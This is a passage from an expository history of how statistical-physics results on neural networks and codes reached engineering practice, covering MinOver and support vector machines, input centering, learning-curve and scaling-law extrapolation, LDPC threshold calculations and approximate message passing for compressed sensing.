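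Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient does not require a prediction of the whole course of learning. Ordinary gradient descent learns some directions much faster than others, as in the linear perceptron. Near the solution of the two-unit problem, the fastest direction converges about 15 times as fast as the slowest. The natural gradient evens out these rates by multiplying each step by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the output. It also suits plateaus, because when two hidden units compute the same thing, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the output. The natural gradient therefore takes large steps in that direction, which is the one that leads to specialization. In 1998 Rattray, Saad and Amari analyzed the method with the overlap equations and found that it sped up both the early and late stages of learning.

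In the model, the inputs have a known Gaussian distribution, so the Fisher matrix can be calculated from the student's weights. Engineers did not know the distribution of real inputs and had to estimate the matrix from examples. For a network with 10,000 weights, the matrix has 100 million entries, and its inverse has to be updated as the weights change. *Learning dynamics on different timescales* (1999) considered a simpler change, rescaling the second-layer weights and the biases (constants added to the weighted sums), and examined whether the natural gradient leads to the same scaling.

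### Examples used more than once

The two-unit student needed about 225 new examples per weight to leave its plateau. People building networks seldom had that many and trained on the same examples repeatedly, as Krogh and Hertz did with their few thousand words.

The derivation assumes that the weighted sums are Gaussian, which fails when training examples are repeated. After the network trains on an example ξ, the weight vector Jᵢ contains the term (η/N) δᵢ ξ. If ξ is used again, this term adds (η/N) δᵢ ξ·ξ, or about ηδᵢ, to the weighted sum, an amount that does not shrink as the network grows. Weighted sums on training examples therefore have a different distribution from those on new inputs, and the overlaps alone no longer determine how training proceeds.

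Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, treated the training set as quenched disorder and used a version of the replica method that follows the system through time, but only for single-layer networks. Inoue and Coolen (2001), in *Dynamics of online Hebbian learning with structurally unrealizable restricted training sets*, found an exact solution for a perceptron trained by Hebb's rule on labels that no perceptron can fully reproduce. One test used half as many examples as inputs, so by t = 4 the student had used each example eight times on average. The calculated distribution of the weighted sums was clearly not Gaussian and matched simulations with 10,000 inputs. The calculated training and generalization errors also agreed closely with simulations.

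Hebb's rule is solvable because each update depends only on the example and its label, so the weights at any time are an explicit sum over past examples. In gradient descent, each update also depends on the student's current error, which depends on all the earlier updates. Sollich and Barber derived equations for soft committee machines trained by gradient descent on a finite training set, but these are exact only if the network is linear or the training set is infinite. In early comparisons with simulations, the equations captured some effects of a finite training set but perhaps not those of local minima.

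Physicists later used dynamical mean-field theory to describe gradient descent with repeated examples for the perceptron. The theory replaces the overlaps at a single time with functions of two times, such as the correlation between the current weights and those at every earlier moment. In their 2023 review, Gabrié and colleagues note that these equations are particularly hard to solve numerically and that nobody had yet extended them to deeper networks.

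### Wider networks and structured inputs

Goldt and colleagues also used the equations to study students with more hidden units than the teacher. Gabrié and colleagues explain that the effect of the extra units depends on the second layer, the weights that combine the hidden units' outputs. If these weights are fixed, only as many student units as the teacher has can specialize usefully. The others add noise, so the error rises with the size of the student. If the student learns the second layer too, several of its units can imitate the same teacher unit, and the second layer averages them. For example, five student units learning from two teacher units form two groups. Averaging within each group reduces the noise, so a larger student does better. The overlaps thus explain how extra units can help, but this explanation assumes that a small network of the same kind produces the correct answers.

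Physicists have also relaxed the assumption that inputs are independent. In the hidden manifold model of Goldt and colleagues, a few hidden variables generate each input, much as an object's position and lighting determine thousands of pixels. The weighted sums are still close to Gaussian, so equations for a few averages still work. Goldt and colleagues show that generalization depends on the number of hidden variables, which may be far smaller than the number of inputs. For inputs that form Gaussian clusters, Gabrié and colleagues report that a two-layer network can learn to separate some arrangements that a model with a fixed random first layer cannot. But to apply either result to photographs, an engineer would have to show that the photographs behave like the model. For the hidden manifold model, the engineer would also have to estimate the manifold's dimension.

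Pérez Ortiz and colleagues calculated the final performance of networks with many hidden units, but far fewer hidden units than inputs, for almost any response function g and any measure of training error. They trained the student network on a fixed set of examples, using all of them at every step. Their replica calculation describes weights drawn at random with a preference for low training error, yet it also accurately predicted the generalization error of networks trained by plain gradient descent. It matched ordinary training more closely than typical-case theory did for the binary perceptron. The calculation also gives the amount of weight decay that brings the student closest to the lowest possible error, which an engineer could use directly if the result applied to real data.

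The theory assumes independent Gaussian inputs, a teacher with the same structure as the student, and a second layer fixed at the correct values. It predicts where training ends but not how long it takes. In part of the range that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues studied, noisy gradient descent takes exponentially long to reach the specialized state. To confirm that the predicted state exists there, they started the student close to the teacher's weights, which an engineer working on a real problem wouldn't know.

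## Three results that engineers at Bell Labs used

Some of the physicists who studied perceptrons also influenced how engineers built working systems. Much of this happened in a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey that worked on reading handwritten digits. Its members included Yann LeCun, Vladimir Vapnik and the physicist Sara Solla, who later solved the soft committee machine with David Saad. The group trained classifiers to maximize the margin, subtracted the mean from every input, and predicted the outcome of a long training run from short ones. An engineer can use all three methods with only the training data and the network's own errors, without a teacher network or a model of the inputs.

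### The MinOver algorithm

The work on margins began in Paris with Hopfield's model of memory. In *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, Krauth and Mézard (1987) looked for couplings that would let a network recover its patterns from badly damaged copies. Earlier methods tested damaged copies and adjusted the couplings whenever recall failed. This was slow because a pattern of N neurons has roughly Nᵏ/k! copies with k errors.

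Krauth and Mézard settled for the simpler aim of making the margin as large as possible. If no coupling is larger than 1/√N in magnitude, each wrong neuron changes a weighted sum by at most 2/√N. The network can therefore correct up to κ√N/2 errors in a pattern with margin κ in a single update. They assumed that a larger margin also helps when recovery takes many updates, and left this for later simulations to test.

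The minimum-overlap algorithm, or MinOver, is designed for weight vectors of fixed length. It first multiplies each input by its label, so that the perceptron classifies an example correctly when the weighted sum of the product's components is positive.

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Compute the weighted sum for every example and find the smallest.
3. If the smallest sum is no larger than a fixed positive number c, add that example, divided by N, to the weights and go back to step 2.
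4. Otherwise stop, and rescale the weight vector to length 1.

The training rule from the 1950s stops as soon as every answer is right, while MinOver keeps going and always corrects the example with the smallest margin.

The majority vote of three inputs again supplies the examples. Example A is (+1, +1, −1), with the answer +1, and example B is (+1, −1, −1), with the answer −1. Multiplied by their labels, they become (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1). Both sums start at zero, so MinOver can begin with A, which gives the weights (⅓, ⅓, −⅓). The sum for B is now −⅓, so MinOver adds B and gets (0, ⅔, 0). Both sums are now ⅔, still below c = 1, so it adds A and B once more and reaches (0, 4/3, 0). Both sums are then 4/3, and the algorithm stops. Scaled to length 1, the final weights are (0, 1, 0), with a margin of 1.

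No other weights of length 1 have a larger margin on these two examples. But the perceptron that MinOver found just copies its second input, so it is wrong on a quarter of all inputs. Equal weights compute the majority exactly, though their margin is only 0.58. With so few examples, the largest margin doesn't guarantee a low generalization error.

Krauth and Mézard proved that MinOver stops after at most (2c + 1)N/κ² corrections, where κ is now the best possible margin. For 100 inputs, 50 random examples and c = 10, this limit is about 2,000 corrections. The margin it finds approaches the best one as c grows, and in their simulations the shortfall shrank roughly as 1/c. The proof holds for any patterns that a perceptron can store, however strongly they are correlated.

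The MinOver algorithm does not use Gardner's capacity formula. Krauth and Mézard ran MinOver on random patterns, extrapolated the margins to infinite N, and found that they agreed with the formula. This agreement confirmed the replica calculation for random data, but the algorithm's guarantee also covers real data.

### From MinOver to the support vector machine

Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls noticing the MinOver paper in Paris while comparing neural networks with kernel methods, which classify a new input by its similarity to stored examples. After moving to Bell Labs, she first used the paper's idea to enlarge the margins of multilayer networks. Vapnik, who shared her office, was promoting a largest-margin algorithm he had invented in the 1960s.

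In 1991 Bernhard Boser, Guyon's husband, decided to program Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. The algorithm had some success with linear boundaries, and Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs. Guyon proposed a shortcut, now called the kernel trick, based on a method that Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had published in 1964. According to Guyon, Vapnik resisted at first because the three had belonged to a competing team at his institute in Russia. Boser tried the shortcut anyway, and the result was the support vector machine.

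Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, explain how it works. The largest-margin weight vector is a combination of the training examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors. To classify a new input x, the machine therefore needs only the products of x with those examples:

D(x) = Σ yₖ aₖ K(xₖ, x) + b,

where yₖ is the label of example xₖ, aₖ is a positive coefficient found in training, b is a constant, and the sign of D gives the answer. For a flat boundary, K is the ordinary product xₖ·x. For a curved boundary, the machine uses K = (xₖ·x + 1)^q, which has the same effect as giving the perceptron all products of up to q inputs.

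Suppose there are two inputs and q = 2. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 1), the dot product is 5, so K = (1 + 5)² = 36. The longer method computes six features for each example, 1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂² and √2x₁x₂, then multiplies the corresponding features and adds the results. This gives 1 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 12, which is also 36. Computing K directly saves little computation here but an enormous amount for images.

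In *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers*, Guyon, Boser and Vapnik tested the machine on 16-by-16-pixel images of digits from real mail. With q = 4 the perceptron has, by their count, about four billion weights, and they trained it on 7,300 images. It misclassified 4.9% of 2,000 new images. The laboratory's own neural network, which had an elaborate architecture designed by engineers for such images, misclassified 5.1% of the same data. The difference is about four images, so the two performed equally well, even though the kernel contained no information about which pixels are neighbors.

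The four billion weights did little harm because the margin limits which boundaries the machine can choose. Removing a training example that is not a support vector leaves the boundary unchanged, so a machine trained without that example still classifies it correctly. If we leave out each example in turn, the share of errors cannot exceed the number of support vectors divided by the number of examples. With 200 support vectors among 7,300 examples, this bound would be about 2.7%. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, and a builder can compute it after training by counting the support vectors.

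The builders also used the coefficients aₖ to choose which training images to inspect. Meaningless or mislabeled images tend to have large coefficients, because the boundary has to bend around them. A linear classifier trained for the largest margin had an error of 15.2% on the mail digits, compared with more than 25% for a linear network that minimized the squared error. After a person checked the images with the largest coefficients and removed the bad ones, the largest-margin classifier's error fell to 10.5%.

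The engineers credited little of this work to physics. Boser and colleagues cite Krauth and Mézard when they introduce the idea of maximizing the margin, but they built their algorithm on the "generalized portrait" method in Vapnik's 1982 book. The companion paper credits Vapnik and a 1969 chapter by P. F. Lambert, and does not cite MinOver. In *Support Vector Machine Software*, Léon Bottou, who wrote the second implementation at Bell Labs, gives a history that does not mention physics. He lists three steps: the largest-margin classifier of Vapnik and Lerner in the 1960s, the kernel trick in 1991, and a version by Cortes and Vapnik in 1994 that tolerates some errors in the training data.

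The support vector machine would probably have existed without MinOver, since Vapnik already had a suitable algorithm. MinOver influenced Guyon, who was already interested in margins when she met Vapnik and then suggested the kernel. She gave this account from memory 25 years later and dated the MinOver paper to 1989 instead of 1987, but the citation in the 1992 paper supports her account.

### Why inputs should have a mean of zero

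*Eigenvalues of covariance matrices* (LeCun, Kanter and Solla, 1991) used physics more directly, to calculate how long a single linear unit takes to learn by gradient descent. The training error is half the mean squared difference between the outputs and the labels. Its curvature depends on a matrix R, whose entry (i, j) is the average over all examples of input i times input j. Along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the solution by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate.

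If the learning rate η is greater than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, training diverges. A safe choice is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. At that rate, the number of steps needed to converge along the slowest direction is proportional to the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

Suppose the inputs are independent, each with mean m and variance v, and there are many examples. The diagonal entries of R are then v + m², and all the others are m². The vector with all entries equal is an eigenvector with eigenvalue Nm² + v, and every perpendicular direction has eigenvalue v.

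With 256 black-and-white pixels that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean m is ½ and the variance v is ¼. The largest eigenvalue is 256 × ¼ + ¼ = 64.25, and the other 255 are 0.25. At a learning rate of 1/64.25, each step reduces the distance to the solution in those 255 directions by 1/257, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 1,180 steps. If the builder first subtracts ½ from every input, the mean is zero and all 256 eigenvalues are 0.25. A learning rate of 4 then reaches the solution in one step.

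With fewer examples the eigenvalues spread out, as they do in Krogh and Hertz's theory of the linear perceptron. For 256 inputs and about 1,500 examples, the eigenvalues after centering lie between 0.086 and 0.5, so the largest is about 5.8 times the smallest. Without centering the ratio is about 750, so centering still removes most of the delay.

LeCun, Kanter and Solla, in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, also found that training is slowest when there are as many examples as weights, because of the same small eigenvalues that cause the peak in test error. Measured by the total number of example presentations, training is fastest at 5.83 examples per weight. They checked the predicted curve of training time by simulating a unit with 100 inputs. The prediction was surprising, but engineers seldom have a reason to choose the size of a data set to speed up training.

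Centering helps on real data because its benefit does not depend on the inputs being independent. For inputs of any kind, the largest eigenvalue of R is at least the sum of the squared means. Centering removes the part that comes from the means, although some eigenvalues remain larger than others because neighboring pixels are correlated. R does not depend on the labels, so an engineer needs only the average of each input, which takes one pass through the data and far less computation than the natural gradient.

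LeCun and colleagues extended the argument to multilayer networks by treating each unit as a linear unit whose inputs are the outputs of the layer below. The logistic function, then a common activation function, gives outputs between 0 and 1, whose mean is usually well above zero, while the hyperbolic tangent gives outputs between −1 and 1. The eigenvalues explained why engineers had already found that networks with the hyperbolic tangent learned faster.

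The theory also suggested two ways to handle any remaining nonzero means. One was to subtract a running average of each unit's output. The other was to make each unit's learning rate inversely proportional to its number of inputs, an early relative of the rules now used to transfer learning rates from small networks to large ones. LeCun and colleagues reported that subtracting running averages reduced learning time considerably in multilayer networks, but gave no figures.

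The best learning rate still depended on the largest eigenvalue, which has no formula in a real multilayer network. LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter showed how to measure it during training. Their method shifts the weights slightly in some direction, measures how the gradient changes, and uses that change as the next direction. Repeating these steps leads to the direction of greatest curvature. An accurate estimate took between one hundred and a few hundred presentations of examples, which is very little computation if the training set has many thousands.

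*Efficient BackProp* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), a training guide that grew out of a 1996 workshop talk, brought the advice to a wide audience. It recommends shifting each input so that its average over the training set is close to zero, scaling the inputs to similar variances, and preferring symmetric functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. Each recommendation takes a few lines of code to implement. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which centers and rescales the signals inside a network during training, and it soon became standard in image networks.

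### Predicting a long training run from short ones

In the early 1990s, training one of the larger digit recognizers on 60,000 images took about three weeks, so the Bell Labs group could not try every design on the full data. Comparing the designs on 10,000 images would have been faster, but the best design for a small data set may not be the best for a large one, because learning curves can cross, as the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) illustrates.

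Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed training each design on several smaller sets and extrapolating. Solla and Vapnik were among the authors. They assumed that the errors on P examples follow

test error = a + b/P^γ,

training error = a − b/P^γ.

Here a is the error with unlimited data. The sum of the two errors is 2a at every P, and their difference is 2b/P^γ, which plots as a straight line with slope −γ on log-log axes. An engineer can therefore get a from the sum, and b and γ from the line.

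Suppose a design has a training error of 1% and a test error of 5% on 1,000 images, and 2% and 4% on 4,000 images. The two errors sum to 6% both times, so a is half that, 3%. The difference between them fell from 4% to 2% when the data quadrupled, so γ is ½. With 64,000 images the difference should be 0.5% and the test error 3.25%. Suppose a rival design has a training error of 3.4% and a test error of 3.8% on 4,000 images. Its test error is lower at this size, but its a is 3.6%, so its test error will be higher on the full data.

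Cortes and colleagues first tested the method on linear classifiers with 256 inputs that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Fits to the errors from training sets of up to 2,560 images closely predicted the errors from training sets of up to 15,360. They then applied the method to a real choice between LeNet, the laboratory's convolutional network, and a larger version with more feature maps. A feature map is a group of units that detect the same feature at different places in an image.

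After training the larger network on 12,000 images, the engineers at Bell Labs could tell that it would do better than the old one, but not by how much. From three measurements, they predicted that training it on all 60,000 images would bring its test error to less than half the old network's. This gave them a strong reason to spend three weeks on the full training run, and the error they then measured was close to the prediction.

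The shape of the curve came from physics. The calculations of Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby supported a curve in which both errors approach a common value symmetrically, with γ between ½ and 1, for large networks that cannot represent the rule exactly. Engineers could not calculate a, b and γ from that theory, but they could measure them. The measurements also showed that γ was smaller for tasks with a larger a, so harder tasks were also learned more slowly, a pattern the theory did not explain.

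The predicted shape of the learning curve is reliable only for large training sets. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues trained small networks on a supercomputer. With many examples, the error fell as 1/P, as predicted, where P is the number of training examples. At medium sizes it fell faster, so extrapolating from that range would have given too low an estimate of the error for larger training sets.

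Corinna Cortes and Lawrence Jackel also used the sum of the training and test errors to test data quality. In their patent, *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*, they average the two errors to estimate a, the error that both approach as the training set grows. The builder doubles the machine's capacity until this estimate changes by no more than 5–10%. The remaining error is roughly that due to noise in the data, which no larger machine can remove, so the builder should improve the data instead.

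The method requires enough examples to keep the training error above zero. If a network fits all its training examples and has a test error of 4%, the average of the two errors is 2% whatever the noise level. The method therefore does not work for the very large networks that fit their training data perfectly.

The group's later work shows the difference between a theory that guides a choice and one that explains it afterwards. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) appeared in a volume on the statistical mechanics of neural networks and compared classifiers on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a reorganized version of the same digits. LeNet 1, with about 3,000 adjustable weights, had an error of 1.7%. Experiments had shown that it was too small for so much data, so the group built LeNet 4, which had about 17,000 weights and an error of 1.1%.

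An ordinary network with 123,300 weights had an error of only 1.6%, which LeCun and colleagues called "somewhat of a mystery" for such a large network. They conjectured that the small weights at the start of training make the network almost linear, and that its effective capacity grows as the weights grow. They reported that theoretical work by Solla seemed to confirm this. The conjecture plausibly explained why the network did well, but the group had found the best size by training networks with different numbers of hidden units.

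### Scaling laws

Extrapolating learning curves became much more important once a single training run cost millions of dollars. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modeling, speech recognition and image classification. The test error again followed power laws in the amount of data, but the exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, below the ½ to 1 in the older theory. Better architectures usually lowered the curve without changing its exponent. Halving the reducible part of the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of ½, about seven times as much with 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much with 0.07.

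In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and colleagues at OpenAI published similar laws for language models, which learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so the training loss is close to the test loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fitted the loss itself rather than the difference between the two. It fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.076 and as the number of tokens to the power −0.095. For a tenfold increase in computation, they recommended a network about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text.

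Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different recommendation in 2022, after training more than 400 language models. One of their fits was

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The computation needed for training is proportional to N × D. If it is fixed, the loss is lowest when N grows as the computation to the power 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.45. Two other methods gave values close to 0.5. They concluded that the network and the text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for roughly three times as much of each.

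DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, of which 0.25 comes from the limited amount of training text and only 0.05 from the limited size of the model. For about the same computation, it predicts a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this model, Chinchilla, and it scored 67.5% on a broad exam on which Gopher had scored 60%. It was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. Other developers then began to train smaller models on far more text.

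The disagreement between the two groups shows that extrapolation can be fragile. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of it to the learning rate, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered on the same schedule in long and short runs, making the short runs look worse than necessary. The DeepMind fit had problems too. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed its data from a figure and obtained exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and a floor of 1.82. These values change the predicted loss of very large models but support the advice to increase size and text in equal proportion, since 0.37/(0.35 + 0.37) is about 0.51.

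Meta used the method for Llama 3 in 2024. Its researchers fitted curves to small training runs and extrapolated to a compute budget thousands of times larger. The fit recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.5 trillion tokens for that budget, and they trained a model with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Builders also deliberately depart from these recommendations, because the formula minimizes only the cost of training, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. For the model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 4,500 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The fitted curve is still useful for such a decision, because it gives the expected loss of a smaller model trained on more text.

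The exponent can be calculated in some solvable models. Suppose a rule depends on many features of the input, and the k-th most important one contributes an amount proportional to 1/k^(1 + s) to the variance of the answers. If P examples are enough to learn roughly the first P features, the remaining error is the sum of the later contributions, which is proportional to 1/P^s. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan made this kind of argument precise for kernel methods in 2020, partly with the replica method. In this picture, an exponent of 0.095 means that the contributions fall only slightly faster than 1/k, so there are always many more minor features left to learn.

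Using such a calculation requires knowing the features and how much each contributes. A kernel method has fixed features, so an engineer can estimate both from data, but a deep network changes its features as it learns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still lists the prediction of scaling laws among ten open directions. It also cites scaling laws that guide the use of computation as an example of theory that already helps practitioners. These laws are fits to measurements, so "theory" is a generous term for them. To find the exponent for a new architecture or a new kind of data, a laboratory still has to train a series of small networks.

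## Error-correcting codes and compressed sensing: the same mathematics with control

Communications engineers have used closely related calculations to design working systems, and the predicted limits are often accurate to two or three decimal places. This is mainly because the theory of random codes assumes random connections between bits, and engineers can build a code that way using a random number generator. The theory of the perceptron assumes random inputs, but real inputs such as photographs are not random.

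### Repairing a message with parity checks

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. In the simplest model, the erasure channel, each bit goes missing with probability e, and the receiver knows which bits are missing. Packet loss on the internet is an example.

A parity check is a group of bits that must contain an even number of ones. The seven-bit Hamming code has three checks. The first covers bits 1, 4, 5 and 7, the second covers bits 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the third covers bits 3, 5, 6 and 7. The sequence 1011010 satisfies all three. Suppose bits 2, 4 and 5 are missing. The third check lacks only bit 5, which must be 0. With bit 5 known, the first check gives bit 4 = 1, and then the second gives bit 2 = 0. This procedure is called message passing, because each check sends a bit its value once the check's other bits are known, and each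 bit sends its value to its checks once it is known.

If bits 4, 5 and 7 go missing instead, every check lacks at least two bits, so message passing cannot start, even though the receiver has enough information to recover them. By the first check, bits 4, 5 and 7 contain an odd number of ones, and by the second, so do bits 4 and 7. Bit 5 is therefore 0. The third check then gives bit 7 = 0, so bit 4 = 1. Optimal decoding combines the checks in this way. On the erasure channel, this means solving a system of linear equations, and the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the message length. For most other kinds of noise, nobody knows a fast method for optimal decoding. Message passing takes time proportional to the message length, but it fails in some cases where the data determine the answer, as in the hard phase of the binary perceptron.

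### The limit of the (3,6) code

A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code has thousands of bits, but each check covers only a few. In the (3,6) code, each bit belongs to three checks and each check covers six bits, chosen at random. A code with 10,000 bits has 5,000 checks, so half the bits carry information, and the code's rate is ½. No code with this rate can reliably recover the message after losing more than half its bits, because fewer bits would then arrive than the message contains.

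Guruswami (2006), in *Iterative Decoding of Low-Density Parity Check Codes*, derives the limit for message passing. Let x be the probability that a message from a bit to a check is still "unknown". The check can supply one of its bits only if it knows the other five, which has probability (1 − x)⁵. In the next round, a bit's message to a given check is unknown if the channel erased the bit and both of its other checks failed to supply it. Hence

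x → e (1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

The formula counts two checks instead of three because each message excludes information that came from its recipient. This keeps the incoming messages independent as long as the connections contain no short loops, which are rare in a large random code.

With 40% of the bits missing, x starts at 0.40 and falls to 0.34, 0.31 and 0.28 in the first three rounds. Progress slows, then speeds up. x is 0.15 after ten rounds, 0.026 after fourteen and about one in a million after seventeen. With 45% missing, x stops falling at 0.355, leaving about 32% of the bits unknown. The threshold between these outcomes is a missing fraction of 0.4294, the minimum of x/(1 − (1 − x)⁵)², which occurs at x = 0.26.

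The same recursion also gives the limit of optimal decoding, e = 0.4882. For each e, it predicts the probability that all three checks fail to supply a bit, (1 − (1 − x)⁵)³. The area under the graph of this probability against e, measured leftward from e = 1, reaches the code's rate, ½, at e = 0.4882.

These limits are for infinitely long codes. In finite codes, the fraction of bits lost varies by chance, and it varies more when the code is shorter. At e = 0.42, a 10,000-bit code loses 4,200 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 49, so the loss exceeds 42.94% in about 3% of messages. With 100,000 bits, the loss exceeds that level in about one message in a billion.

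Guruswami explains that for symmetric channels and decoders, the probability of failure is the same for every codeword, so a photograph gets the same protection as a string of coin tosses. The engineer chooses every part of the model except the noise, which is much simpler to measure than the distribution of photographs.

### Information theorists and physicists

In a doctoral thesis completed in 1960, Robert Gallager introduced LDPC codes, message-passing decoding, and the method of tracking the average share of wrong messages from round to round. Apart from a few papers, researchers then neglected the codes for more than thirty years, so even a theory that offers engineering control can go unused for decades.

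After the codes' revival in the 1990s, Richardson and Urbanke (2001) extended Gallager's method to a broad class of channels in *The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding*. Following Michael Luby and colleagues, they analyzed a whole ensemble of codes instead of particular ones. They proved that almost every long code in the ensemble performs close to the average, and that exceptions become exponentially rare as the length grows. On a channel that flips bits instead of erasing them, Gallager could follow only a few rounds of decoding and found that the (3,6) code tolerates at least 7% flipped bits. Richardson and Urbanke's calculation raised this figure to 8.4%. The limit for any code of this rate is 11%.

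Physicists reached equivalent equations from spin glasses. Nicolas Sourlas pointed out in 1989 that one can treat the bits of a code as spins and its checks as interactions among them. In 1998 Yoshiyuki Kabashima and David Saad connected message passing to the Bethe approximation, an old method in magnetism, as *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) recounts. Montanari, in *Two Lectures on Iterative Coding and Statistical Mechanics*, derives the decoding equations and identifies them as the physicists' equations for a spin glass in which each spin has few neighbors. Franz, Leone and colleagues, in *The Dynamic Phase Transition for Decoding Algorithms*, found that the best fast decoders they studied fail at the noise level where the corresponding spin model undergoes a dynamic transition and becomes trapped in poor states. Their table lists the same limits for the (3,6) code, 0.4294 and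 0.4882, but they calculated the first with the coding theorists' method.

The physicists explained why decoding fails where it does, but the information theorists had the algorithm first and did most of the design work. Physics contributed more to the next advance, which depended on the relation between the two limits.

### Closing the gap with a chain of codes

An obvious way to strengthen a code is to put each bit in more checks. This improves optimal decoding but makes message passing worse. Franz and colleagues list limits of 0.4995 for optimal decoding and 0.3416 for message passing with the (5,10) code, and 0.5000 and 0.2798 with the (7,14) code. Message passing gets worse because a check that covers fourteen bits can supply a missing one only if the other thirteen are known.

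Engineers first got around this with irregular codes, in which some bits belong to many checks and others to few. The decoder determines the well-connected bits early, and they help it determine the rest. Richardson, Shokrollahi and Urbanke (2001), in *Design of Capacity-Approaching Irregular Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, used the theory to choose how many checks the bits should belong to, and their codes came extremely close to the limit for any code. This is full engineering control, because the calculation specifies how many bits should belong to two checks, how many to three, and so on.

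Irregular codes that perform this well usually need many bits with only two checks. These codes tend to contain small groups of bits that message passing cannot recover, so a few errors remain even at low noise. In the 1990s, Alberto Jiménez Feltström and Kamil Zigangirov invented another design that avoids this compromise. Others found by calculation that it worked surprisingly well, and *Threshold Saturation via Spatial Coupling* (Kudekar, Richardson and Urbanke, 2010) explained how.

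The engineer places many copies of the (3,6) code in a row and rewires them so that each bit has one check at its own position, one to the left and one to the right. The row needs extra checks at both ends. These cover only two bits each, and the checks one position further in cover four, instead of the usual six, so the bits near the ends are easier to recover. Once those bits are known, they help the checks one position further in, and recovery spreads inward from both ends until the two waves meet.

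| Copies in the chain | Rate | Limit for message passing | Limit for optimal decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no chain) | 0.500 | 0.4294 | 0.4882 |
| 9 | 0.389 | 0.5120 | 0.5742 |
| 17 | 0.441 | 0.4888 | 0.5270 |
| 33 | 0.470 | 0.4882 | 0.5058 |
| 65 | 0.485 | 0.4882 | 0.4964 |
| 257 | 0.496 | 0.4882 | 0.4899 |

Short chains have higher limits partly because the extra checks lower the rate. As the chain grows, the rate returns to ½, but the limit for message passing stays at 0.4882, the optimal limit of the original code, instead of falling back to 0.4294. In a chain, including each bit in more checks also no longer lowers the limit, so chained copies of the (7,14) code can approach 0.5000 instead of 0.2798.

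Kudekar and colleagues proved this for the erasure channel and a slightly different chain, in which each connection goes to a random position within a window. Their proof requires a window of more than 65,000 positions, although three are enough in the calculations above. They called this bound weak and expected much smaller windows to work. The proof uses a link between the two limits, which Cyril Méasson, Andrea Montanari, Richardson and Urbanke had found earlier. Montanari had come to coding from spin-glass physics. Kudekar and colleagues later extended the proof to all binary channels with symmetric noise.

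LDPC codes now protect data in 5G mobile networks, though not in this chained form. Phones need codes of many lengths and rates, including short ones, for which the theory of infinitely long codes is less reliable. Designers start from the typical code and improve on it by removing short loops from its random connections and testing the results by simulation.

### Recovering a sparse signal from few measurements

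Compressed sensing recovers a list of N numbers, the signal, from M measurements, where M is smaller than N. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the N numbers, and the weights form a matrix A. Recovery is possible if the signal is sparse, meaning only K of its entries are nonzero. An image becomes roughly sparse after a suitable transformation, so a magnetic resonance scanner can take fewer measurements and finish sooner.

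The problem resembles learning from a teacher. The signal corresponds to the teacher's weights, the rows of A to the training inputs, and M/N to the load. Without noise, K + 1 measurements are enough in principle, but finding the signal would mean trying every set of K positions. The usual practical method is to choose, from the signals that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This requires more measurements, and on the largest problems of 2009 it took minutes or hours.

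Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, found a much faster algorithm that needs no more measurements than this one. Approximate message passing (AMP) starts with an estimate s of zero and repeats two steps:

r = y − As + (k/M) · (previous r),

s = η(s + Aᵀr).

Here y is the list of measurements, r is the corrected mismatch between y and the estimate, and k is the number of nonzero entries in s. The function η sets every entry below a threshold to zero and moves the others toward zero by the same amount.

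Without the term (k/M) · (previous r), this is a standard method that engineers had used for years. Each entry of s + Aᵀr is the true value plus interference from the errors in all the other entries, much as a neuron in Hopfield's memory receives interference from other patterns. The interference is Gaussian in the first round but not in later rounds, because the estimate then depends on A and each entry's earlier influence comes back to it through the measurements. The extra term subtracts this feedback. Physicists call it the Onsager reaction term, from equations that David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer wrote for spin glasses in 1977.

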